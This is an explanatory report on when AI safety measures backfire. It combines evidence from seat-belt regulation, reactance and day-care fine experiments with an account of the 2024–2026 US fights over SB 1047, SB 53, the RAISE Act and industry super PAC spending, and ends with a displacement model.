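# How well-intended measures to promote beneficial AI can backfire

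## What it means for a measure to backfire

A measure, in this report, is any deliberate attempt to change what AI developers do, such as a law, technical standard, incentive, pledge, published warning, protest or call for a pause. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners take such measures, usually to promote beneficial AI, meaning artificial intelligence designed and used so that it is safe and good for society. A measure backfires when, judged by its own aim, it makes things worse than they would have been without it.

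A price ceiling on bread, meant to help poor households, can backfire. Millers divert flour to other products, some bread goes to the black market, and the average price of a loaf may go up. The economist Albert Hirschman (1988) gave this example in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* and added that this outcome is not certain. It depends on how much flour is diverted.

### Gains, losses and the counterfactual

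Two quantities decide the matter. The direct gain, D, is the good that a measure does in the way its designers had in mind. The offsetting loss, O, is the harm that arises because people react to the measure. Both are differences from the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the measure. The net effect is D − O, which leaves three possibilities:

- If O is smaller than D, there is a partial offset. Side effects cancel some of the gain, and the measure still helps.
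- If O equals D, the measure is futile.
- If O is larger than D, the measure has backfired.

Suppose AI systems that give medical advice cause 100 serious injuries a year in some country, and the legislature requires testing before sale. Testing catches faults that would have injured 30 people, so D is 30. It also raises prices, and some patients turn to untested chatbots, which injure 10 people who would otherwise have been unharmed, so O is 10. The yearly total falls to 80, and the law has worked despite a partial offset. If the chatbots had injured 30 people, the total would have stayed at 100, and if they had injured 45, it would have risen to 115, a backfire. In all three versions, a reporter could find patients whom the law had hurt. Finding them would prove that O is above zero, but not that it exceeds D.

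Whether a law backfired also depends on which outcomes we count. Suppose O is still 10, and the same systems catch 200 serious illnesses early each year, but delays from testing cut this to 150. If we count only injuries, the law comes out ahead by 20. If we count illnesses caught minus injuries caused, weighting each equally, the total falls from 100 to 70, so the law backfires by 30. Beneficial AI is supposed to be both safe and useful, so either way of counting is defensible, and two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether an AI law backfired.

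Whether a measure has backfired also depends on the period evaluated. Suppose there would be 100 injuries a year without the law. With it, there are 80 a year for two years, then 115 a year for the next three as more patients turn to untested tools. An evaluator who looks after two years finds that the law prevented 40 injuries. One who looks after five years finds 5 more injuries than there would have been without it. The harm can just as easily come first and the benefit later.

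The choice of comparison causes the most confusion. A critic may show that a better-drafted law would have brought injuries down to 60. The actual law, at 80, still left patients better off than no law would have, so it has not backfired. The exception is when the legislature would have passed the better law if the weaker one had not taken its place. The correct comparison is then 60, and the weaker law did leave patients worse off, but this conclusion depends on a prediction about what the legislature would have done.

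The legal scholar Peter Salib made this point in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), which defends New York's RAISE Act, a bill (since enacted) requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and take appropriate precautions against disasters. Some critics wanted a federal law instead. Salib replied that rejecting the bill makes sense only if one can describe a better law and has reason to expect Congress to pass it. He found little of either in the critics' arguments.

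### Who reacts, and why it matters

The losses that offset a measure's benefits can come from a firm other than the one the measure targets. This matters in AI because the work is divided between general-purpose developers, who build broad models for others to adapt, and specialists, who adapt such a model to one use, such as reading X-rays or drafting contracts, and sell the result. In the invented case above, the testing law might bind the specialist who sells the medical tool, while the new injuries come from a general-purpose chatbot that the law does not cover.

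A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, so the set of models that qualify changes every few months. Legislators need a fixed threshold, and some have based it on spending. The RAISE Act, in the version that Salib described, applied to developers that spend at least $100 million on training. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are available for anyone to download and run. Once others have copies, the developer cannot recall them, and a rule that binds only the developer no longer covers everyone who uses the model.

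Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, focused on how developers react to efforts to promote beneficial AI. He treated getting developers to choose safer designs as a social problem, distinct from the technical problem of creating those designs, and he distinguished extrinsic from intrinsic measures. Extrinsic measures are constraints or incentives that outsiders impose regardless of what developers want. They generally rest on the assumption that developers would not choose beneficial designs unprompted, so they need ways to check compliance and punish evasion. Intrinsic measures try to make developers want to build beneficial AI. Baum's examples include cultivating social norms within AI communities, choosing messengers whom developers respect, framing the message attractively and stigmatising AI that is not beneficial.

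Baum argued that developers react to extrinsic measures, and that their reaction can decide whether a measure works. He observed that laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, although the authorities rarely enforce them. His contrasting example was a constitutional ban on flag burning, which some people believe would lead to more flag burning, because it would become a protest against the suppression of free speech. Psychologists have named two such counterproductive reactions. Reactance is the urge to resist when one feels a freedom being taken away, and crowding out is the weakening of a person's own motive to do right once a payment or penalty is attached.

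The dog-waste example carries more weight than the flag-burning one, because Baum reported that the dog-waste laws work but described the flag-burning effect only as something people sometimes believe. Still, if few people burn flags, a ban can prevent very little flag burning, and a modest number of protesters would be enough to push O above D. The same would hold for a measure against something that hardly any AI developers do.

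Baum acknowledged that he had little evidence from AI itself. Almost nobody had studied how to promote beneficial AI, so he drew on better-studied fields such as environmental protection. That is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but it cannot settle whether AI developers would respond to a new rule more like the dog owners or the flag burners.

### The seat-belt case

Probably the best-known argument that a safety rule undid itself is about cars, and researchers have spent decades checking it. In the mid to late 1960s the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel better protected drive more recklessly. As he recalled in an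 interview with Chicago Booth Review (2016), he compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the regulation, which was the right approach. The comparison showed no benefit, and further work suggested that the rules had caused more accidents.

Peltzman's main claim, reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". That is futility, with O equal to D, though it is easy to retell as a backfire. The sociologist Leon Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, described the supposed mechanism, in which the rules saved people inside cars but extra deaths among people outside them cancelled the gain. So on Peltzman's own account, regulation reduced occupant deaths, increased pedestrian deaths, left total deaths unchanged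 and increased accidents, and whether it backfired depends on which of these one counts. Peltzman put the point more mildly in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a booklet from the same year as his study, which judged the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

Even the claim that the standards were futile held up poorly. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that Peltzman's time-series equations, when reconstructed, were too unstable for prediction. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model on richer data and found little or no offset. In *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), Robertson examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. He credited the federal standards with some 37,000 fewer deaths. The regulated cars also had somewhat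 fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, where Peltzman's theory predicts more. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found the clearest partial offset, with some riskier driving, but the protection from the equipment was far larger.

Peltzman had studied equipment in cars. States later began requiring people to wear seat belts, starting with New York in December 1984. These laws gave researchers a better test because states adopted them at different times and enforced them differently. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from all fifty states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. They reasoned that a belt protects only the person wearing it, so if belted drivers grow careless, deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should rise.

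Cohen and Einav found that when seat belt laws increased belt use, deaths among occupants clearly fell, while the effect on people outside cars was indistinguishable from zero. A crude comparison seems to support Peltzman, since one percent more belt use went with about 0.16 percent more deaths among people outside cars. But the association became negative once Cohen and Einav allowed for lasting differences between states. People also buckle up more when the roads are dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together without either causing the other. To avoid this problem, Cohen and Einav based their finding only on changes in belt use that the laws had produced.

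A measure that delivers less than its sponsors promised may have no offsetting loss at all. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government had promised 5,536. They traced the shortfall to an assumption in the government's forecast, which relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes instead of the roadside surveys behind the national usage rate. The shortfall therefore came from overestimating D, not from O, the lives lost to more careless driving.

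In one version of the analysis, deaths outside cars rose by about 8 percent in states where police could stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt, while occupant deaths fell by about 6 percent. Cohen and Einav could not explain the rise and doubted that careless driving caused it. Applied to the country's roughly 5,000 deaths a year outside cars and 35,000 among occupants, these percentages give very roughly 400 lives lost and 2,100 saved. Even if careless driving caused the whole rise, the reading most favourable to Peltzman, O would be about a fifth of D.

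Newer data have not changed these findings much. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the series to 2019. Laws with strong enforcement reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent, and the main estimates show no effect on deaths outside cars. But when Anderson and colleagues weighted states by population, three of the four versions showed more deaths outside cars where a state had moved from weak to strong enforcement. So deaths outside cars offset at most a modest share of the lives saved inside them.

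### A very old objection

In 1936 the sociologist Robert K. Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", an essay on why deliberate acts have unforeseen results. He attributed these to ignorance, error, an urgent interest in the immediate result, commitment to values that forbid weighing the consequences, and predictions that change the behaviour they describe. Merton also warned against treating "unforeseen" as a synonym for "undesirable", since unforeseen results can be good.

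Hirschman was interested in people who drop that caution. His lecture was an early version of *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), which The New York Review of Books describes as a study of the standard objections to any reform. Hirschman identified three such objections, which he called perversity (the reform will produce the opposite of what it intends), futility (it will change nothing) and jeopardy (it will endanger some earlier achievement). Perversity is the charge that a reform will backfire. He traced it from Edmund Burke on the French Revolution, through opponents of the widening franchise, to critics of the welfare state, and its wording barely changed over that time. In 1833 Edward Bulwer-Lytton called the English Poor Laws, which gave relief to the destitute, the "arch-creator of distress". In 1984 Charles Murray wrote that American welfare programmes had tried to provide for the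 poor and produced more poor people.

Believing that a measure backfires can also do harm. In 1834 Parliament acted on such a claim about poor relief and confined relief to workhouses grim enough to deter people from entering. According to Hirschman, the resulting cruelty discredited the argument for a long time.

Hirschman accepted that perverse effects sometimes occur, and he did not try to refute each of these critics, but he doubted that such effects were common. Some policies provoke hardly any reaction. For example, few people will blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. When people do react, part of the gain usually survives, and he too used seat belts as an example. Policymaking also tends to be repetitive and incremental, so legislators can notice a perverse tendency and correct it. This last reason applies least well to AI, because it assumes that people notice mistakes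 in time and can undo them. That may not hold when models change within months or when a developer has already released the weights.

Hirschman had also checked one case himself. Law 200, a Colombian statute of 1936, aimed to turn tenant farmers into owners. Most local accounts held that landowners had responded by evicting their tenants, turning them into landless labourers. Hirschman went through the historical record and concluded that the law had produced a variety of useful results and did not deserve its reputation. Conservatives and radicals had both repeated the story of its failure, which is a reason not to judge a backfire claim by the politics of the person making it.

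The main difference between a sound claim and a rhetorical one is whether the analysis could have reached the opposite conclusion. Salib noticed that many complaints about AI bills (vague terms, overstretched enforcers, fines that hurt small firms most) would apply to any law. These complaints may all be true, but they don't show whether a particular bill does more harm than good. A sound claim sets out the measure's aim, and the standard for judging it, before anyone counts the effects. It identifies who reacts to the measure and by what steps their reaction does harm. Most importantly, it estimates the size of both D and O and describes what could realistically have happened without the measure. Critics of regulation tend to leave out D, and its defenders are just as prone to leave out O.

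### How much different kinds of evidence can show

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the measure, but some kinds of evidence come closer to showing it than others. Evidence about whether a real measure backfired can reasonably be ranked, from strongest to weakest, as follows.

1. A natural experiment, in which circumstances expose some places or firms to a measure and leave comparable ones without it. The staggered belt laws are a good specimen. D and O both appear under real conditions. The danger is that the places that adopt a measure differed beforehand, which is why Cohen and Einav checked whether states had passed their laws in response to trends in road deaths.
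2. A laboratory or field experiment, in which researchers decide who faces the measure, ideally at random. A field experiment inside working firms would belong at the top of the list. Laboratory work gives a clean comparison but may leave out the reaction that matters. Laboratory evidence indicates that belts prevent 40 to 50 percent of deaths among front-seat passengers in a given crash, and it cannot reveal whether belted drivers crash more often.
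3. A sequence of events: the measure came, and then things got worse. Several early belt studies compared deaths before and after a law in this way, and could not separate the law from publicity campaigns or better cars in the same years.
4. Testimony from people who were involved or who watched. It can reveal motives that no statistic records, but witnesses often have a stake, and a story that everyone repeats can still be wrong, as with Law 200.
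5. A formal model, which derives a backfire from stated assumptions about what each party wants and can do. Game theorists give "regulatory backfiring" an exact definition in such models. A model ranks last here only because it contains no observation of the measure at work. For working out how a backfire could happen, and which quantities to go and measure, it may be the best tool of the five. Peltzman's theory of the overconfident driver was perfectly coherent in 1975; finding out how many pedestrians it applied to took decades of road data.

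## Resentment and organised opposition

In Peltzman's theory, drivers cancel the benefit of a safety rule by driving less carefully. People can also cancel a rule's benefit because they resent it. The resentment may be confined to one researcher, or it may grow into a political campaign with a budget above $100 million. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on individual resentment for decades. Organised opposition is harder to test, but AI offers one large case, which starts with a California bill in 2024.

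### How resentment starts in one person

*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) presents the theory of reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, as a chain of four steps. First, a person must believe she is free to do something, which means that she knows about it and feels able to do it. Then something limits that behaviour or rules it out. This arouses reactance, which researchers now usually measure as a mixture of anger and hostile thoughts. Finally, she tries to get the freedom back. The most direct way is to do the forbidden thing, which Brehm called the boomerang effect. She may also encourage other people to do it, criticise whoever made the rule, or find the forbidden option more attractive.

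An AI researcher who has always released his code may resent a new laboratory rule that makes him ask permission first. He may obey it and still spend the next year telling colleagues that the people who wrote it are fools. A student who joins the laboratory later may not resent the rule, because she never had the freedom it took away. People also react when they see others lose a freedom, though more slowly, so a law that binds five companies could also annoy researchers at many others.

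Much of the evidence comes from health messages. The usual experiment compares a bossy text that uses words like "must" and "should" with a softer one that uses "perhaps" and "maybe". In 1991 Bensley and Wu found that bossy warnings against drinking increased college students' alcohol consumption more than soft ones did. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite a study of American students who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21 and made them underage.

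Neither result establishes a backfire. Comparing a bossy message with a soft one can't show whether the bossy one is worse than no message. The extra drinking among students counts towards O, the offsetting loss, but to judge the drinking-age law we would also need to know D, the harm it prevented among everyone else.

Reviewers have found the effect in many settings, but the evidence has gaps. *A 50-Year Review of Psychological Reactance Theory* (Rosenberg and Siegel, 2018) covers work in social psychology, clinical psychology and communication research. Harsher threats and obvious attempts to persuade arouse stronger reactance. Brehm also predicted that people would react more strongly when they lost a larger share of their freedoms, but few researchers have tested this, and one of the tests did not support it. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (2015) also left many issues to clarify.

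People also differ in how they react to being controlled. When one experiment described COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory instead of voluntary, only people who scored high on a questionnaire about resisting control reported more reactance, though some psychologists doubt that such questionnaires measure a stable trait. In another experiment, a controlling message provoked people who had felt safe and certain beforehand, while those who had felt uncertain reacted no worse to it than to a supportive message. If this second result carries over to AI, a safety rule should provoke the least resentment among developers who already doubt that their systems are safe.

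### A fine that doubled lateness

Crowding out can happen without anger. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) ran the classic experiment, reported in *A Fine is a Price*, at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four changed nothing. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without giving a reason.

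Averaging the figures across centres gives the following numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week.

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled after centres introduced a fine meant only to reduce it, and it did not fall when they removed the fine. The centres that imposed the fine were chosen at random, and lateness hardly changed at the comparison centres, so this is a documented, though small, backfire.

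The popular explanation is that parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now saw the fine as payment for the extra time and felt that they owed nothing more. Gneezy and Rustichini set out another explanation, which does not depend on parents feeling less guilty. The contract had not specified what would happen to parents who came late too often, so a cautious parent might have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling the child. The fine showed parents that the worst outcome was paying 10 shekels. They tested this over three or four weeks, found that nothing else happened, and came late more often, and removing the fine could not restore their earlier uncertainty.

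A follow-up offers further but inconclusive support. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the design in ten centres and recorded each family separately. It also allowed an outside economist to call the managers and ask about the study. Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time it rose further after the fine was removed. The increase was largest in families that had often been late before. This looks at least as much like habitual latecomers learning how little they risked as like parents losing a sense of duty. A loss of duty might have been expected to change the punctual families most, because they had more of it to lose.

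Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, got the opposite result when it began fining parents in January 2013 for collecting children late from its 32 leisure centres. *La construction d’une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of nearly 40 percent. The town had involved parents in a working group on the scheme, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, not by the cost. The fine grew with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents still had something worse than a fine to fear. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so it is weaker evidence than the Haifa study, and it can't show which feature of the scheme caused the drop.

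In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people in online surveys and asked what they would do. Respondents said they would be late less often with a fine, and their answers did not show the expected change in moral attitudes. This failure to replicate weakens the idea that fines routinely remove people's sense of duty, but it does not overturn the Haifa field experiment, because people may predict their own behaviour badly.

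The studies that Deschamps and Pénin summarise found effects in both directions. Small payments reduced the amount of blood that students offered to give, and larger payments raised it again. Swiss citizens became less willing to accept a nuclear-waste site nearby when they were offered compensation. But a reward can strengthen people's own motive if they take it as recognition. The worst design seems to be a small, fixed penalty that replaces a vaguer and more worrying threat. Some fines for AI companies could fit that description, although a company that breaks a safety law, unlike the parents in Haifa, also risks a lawsuit and bad publicity.

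### When NeurIPS asked about broader impacts

AI researchers faced a mild version of such a measure in 2020. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and consequences for society, good and bad. Authors who thought the question did not apply to their work could write that. The measure was extrinsic, since anyone who wanted to present at the conference had to comply, but the hope was that writing the statement would also motivate researchers intrinsically, by getting them to think about harm.

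Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed authors that year for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* and found that some valued the exercise while others regarded it as a burden. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the papers at the conference and found that authors varied in their engagement and willingness to discuss harms. Their lessons included the need for better incentives and clearer guidance. In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that covered limitations, reproducibility and whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society.

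Irritated authors and thin statements amount to weak compliance. The requirement would have backfired only if it made researchers care less about harm or do less to prevent it. Nobody measured their concern beforehand or used a comparison group, so a small backfire could have gone unnoticed, but the surveys contain no evidence of one. The case also provides little evidence about how researchers would react to stricter rules, because a perfunctory paragraph took almost no effort to write.

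### SB 1047 and the fight over state laws

The first large political fight over AI safety rules began in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers that spent more than $100 million training a model to publish a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and some critics warned that companies would leave the state. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

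Wiener amended the bill repeatedly. As Salib recounted, critics had called early drafts too vague about when an AI system counted as having caused a disaster, so the sponsors excluded cases in which the system merely repeated information already available online. The bill barred private lawsuits and capped penalties. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

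Some opponents wanted more than a veto. In 2024 the policy writers Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein called for federal law to override all state regulation of AI, which is known as preemption. By mid-2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on such regulation in a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, and a later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounted.

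Meanwhile the industry built an electoral organisation, Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. It is a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they stay independent of the candidates. Its donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped to conceive it (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026), though the AI companies insist that they are independent of the super PACs. Leading the Future (2025) promised to support candidates who would advance a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework for AI".

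Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown, who lost. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) described how Leading the Future copied this approach, with advertisements that discussed jobs or immigration and did not have to mention AI. Meta set up its own committees for state elections, with $45 million for one and $20 million for another in California.

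Supporters of regulation organised too. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, had founded a rival network, Public First. Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First in February 2026.

President Donald Trump joined the effort against state AI laws in December 2025. Because a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, his order directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. By June 2026 the administration's push had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

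### The race against Alex Bores

The first opponent chosen by the super PAC Leading the Future was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, attributed the attack to anger at his bill. The group replied that it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators. That was probably its purpose, since a super PAC that deters legislators from sponsoring AI bills doesn't need to defeat every sponsor.

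Leading the Future's attack on Alex Bores seemed to help him at first. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, judged that becoming the industry's first enemy had lifted Bores, who was nowhere near the front of the field. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31 percent on the day before the vote, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Super PACs that favoured AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him, compared with just over $8 million spent by Leading the Future.

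Bores lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher, by about 35 percent to 39 with most votes counted. It is hard to tell how the AI money affected the result, because Lasher also had endorsements from the retiring congressman and the governor, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave at least $10 million to support him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Lasher was not an ally of the industry. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and he had also supported a national moratorium on building data centres.

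Leading the Future lost some support because of its victory, as the resentment that had worked against a regulator's sponsor then worked against the people who had attacked him. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation after an outcry from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October.

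### The elections of November 2026

NDTV Profit counted 41 winners among the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, with two races still undecided. Ten of the 17 candidates that Public First backed won. These totals greatly overstate the industry group's success, because many of its candidates held safe seats and had little record on AI. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which summarised reporting by WIRED, most of its candidates in competitive races lost. The losers included Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

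Several of the winners may not vote as the group's donors hoped. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won seats in Congress with help from Public First.

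Public opinion had moved against the industry by then. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, after several cyberattacks that used AI and a year of protests over data centres. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* described Democrats running successfully against technology companies and their donors. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, argued that members of Congress would now fear voters more than industry money. He works for a progressive advocacy group and has reason to want this to be true, but the results in contested seats are consistent with his view.

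California's legislature is the exception, which matters because the state writes much of the country's AI law. Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats* (2026) reports that at least nine new Democratic legislators had business backing, after technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million. In one Assembly district, interest groups spent $9.2 million opposing the labour leader Ada Briceño and supporting her more moderate Democratic rival. Most of that money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Briceño, who had been leading in her campaign's polls, blamed the spending for her defeat.

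Still, only part of this spending was openly about AI. Meta's California committee says it wants legislators who are receptive to "AI innovation", but the two largest groups deny promoting any particular issue. Larsen, who gave one of them much of its money, had also funded a committee that spent $3.3 million supporting Bores in New York. Nobody yet knows how the new legislators will vote on safety bills.

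### The laws that passed anyway

California still passed an AI safety law after the opposition to SB 1047. When Newsom vetoed that bill, he asked a group of experts to advise on AI policy, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, partly on their report. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. It omits SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care.

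New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. This was the same month as Trump's order and a few weeks after Leading the Future had named Bores as a target. Salib had described penalties of $10 million to $30 million, but the final fines were lower, as Janssen (2026) noted in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. The signed version allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027, so its benefits are still only predicted.

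Illinois later passed SB 315, and California's governor signed further AI bills in September 2026. That month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that the company wanted binding federal regulation, although its president had helped to pay for the campaign against state laws. This was a partial reversal, because OpenAI had already argued that only the federal government should regulate AI, and a national law could impose duties on developers while overriding stricter state laws. Critics also suspect large companies of wanting regulation for their own benefit.

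Even the proposals to override state laws had become more demanding. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, though states could still regulate its use. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Because this penalty grows with delay, it is more like the one in Asnières than the one in Haifa. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains that a Senate draft by the Republican Marsha Blackburn would override state laws only where they conflict with it.

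The House draft borrowed heavily from SB 53, the law it would freeze. Both use a $500 million revenue threshold, require a published "frontier AI framework", and define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The ten-year ban proposed in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI and created no federal safety duties. A year later, the main House proposal for preemption included audits.

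### Did SB 1047 provoke its opponents?

The evidence that it did is mainly the timing and the choice of targets. The call for complete preemption appeared during the fight over SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz opposed that bill and then helped finance Leading the Future, which singled out the sponsor of a similar bill in New York. A cautious legislator could reasonably conclude that introducing an ambitious AI bill is now politically risky.

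But a large campaign would probably have come anyway. Fairshake's success in the 2024 elections, weeks after the veto, showed how well such spending could work, and AI companies had far more money at stake than crypto companies did. The administration's hostility did not depend on a burdensome law either. One of Trump's first acts in office was to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, which, as Salib pointed out, contained no substantive safety mandates and mostly told agencies to study risks with the companies. SB 1047 also never became law, and the industry objected to differing state rules of many kinds.

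SB 1047 probably made the opposition angrier and better organised, and may have made it start sooner. Blaming the bill for the whole campaign would greatly overstate O. Showing that the bill backfired would also require evidence that safety law ended up weaker than it would have been without the bill, and the evidence suggests it ended up stronger. SB 1047 is linked to SB 53 by the same senator, the same governor and a group of experts appointed at the time of the veto, which is a much more direct connection than the one between SB 1047 and Leading the Future.

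Opposition did weaken the legislation. SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have, and New York reduced its fines. The results are disappointing compared with the bills their sponsors first wrote, and some legislators may have dropped bills that nobody will ever count. But the laws are still a gain over mid-2025, when, by Salib's count, no state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk. On the evidence so far, then, the resentment offset only part of the benefit. This conclusion could change if Congress replaced the state laws with something weaker, which was a serious possibility for most of 2026.

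By December it had become less likely. Democrats had won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had written with Obernolte, so that it would set a minimum safety standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving states free to pass stricter ones. The new version would also expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

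Passing such a law will be harder than blocking it. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The Democrats will be four short, and Trump could also veto a bill. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign. Lau and colleagues expect that the states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats took full control of six more of them in November.

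## Displacement of work to less regulated places and firms

A company that dislikes a rule can fight it, as several did with SB 1047, or move the regulated work somewhere the rule does not apply, which is called displacement. The work may move to another state or to a rival firm, and sometimes the same people continue it through a workaround. Opponents of AI rules often cite this danger, but proving that work has moved is not enough to prove that a rule backfired.

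### How much work has to move

Let h0 be the hazard of one unit of work without the rule, for example the injuries to expect from a million miles of test driving. The rule lowers the hazard to h1 for work that stays under it. Work that escapes has a hazard of h2, which is higher than h1. If a share s of the work escapes and the total amount of work does not change, the average hazard is (1 − s) × h1 + s × h2. The rule backfires when this average exceeds h0, and rearranging gives the condition:

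s > (h0 − h1) / (h2 − h1)

Suppose each unit of work causes 10 injuries without the rule, 6 under it, and 16 wherever work moves to avoid it. The rule then reduces total injuries only if less than (10 − 6) / (16 − 6), or 40 percent, of the work moves. With 100 units of work, there would be 1,000 injuries without the rule. With the rule, there would be 900 if 30 units move, 1,000 if 40 move, and 1,100 if 50 move.

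The threshold changes a good deal with the inputs.

| Hazard without the rule (h0) | Under the rule (h1) | Where work escapes (h2) | Share that must escape before the rule backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 16 | more than 40% |
| 10 | 9 | 16 | more than 14% |
| 10 | 6 | 12 | more than 67% |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | the rule cannot backfire |

A weak rule, as in the second row, does so little good that even a small amount of displaced work can outweigh it. A strict rule does more good, so it takes more displacement to outweigh it, but it also gives firms more reason to leave.

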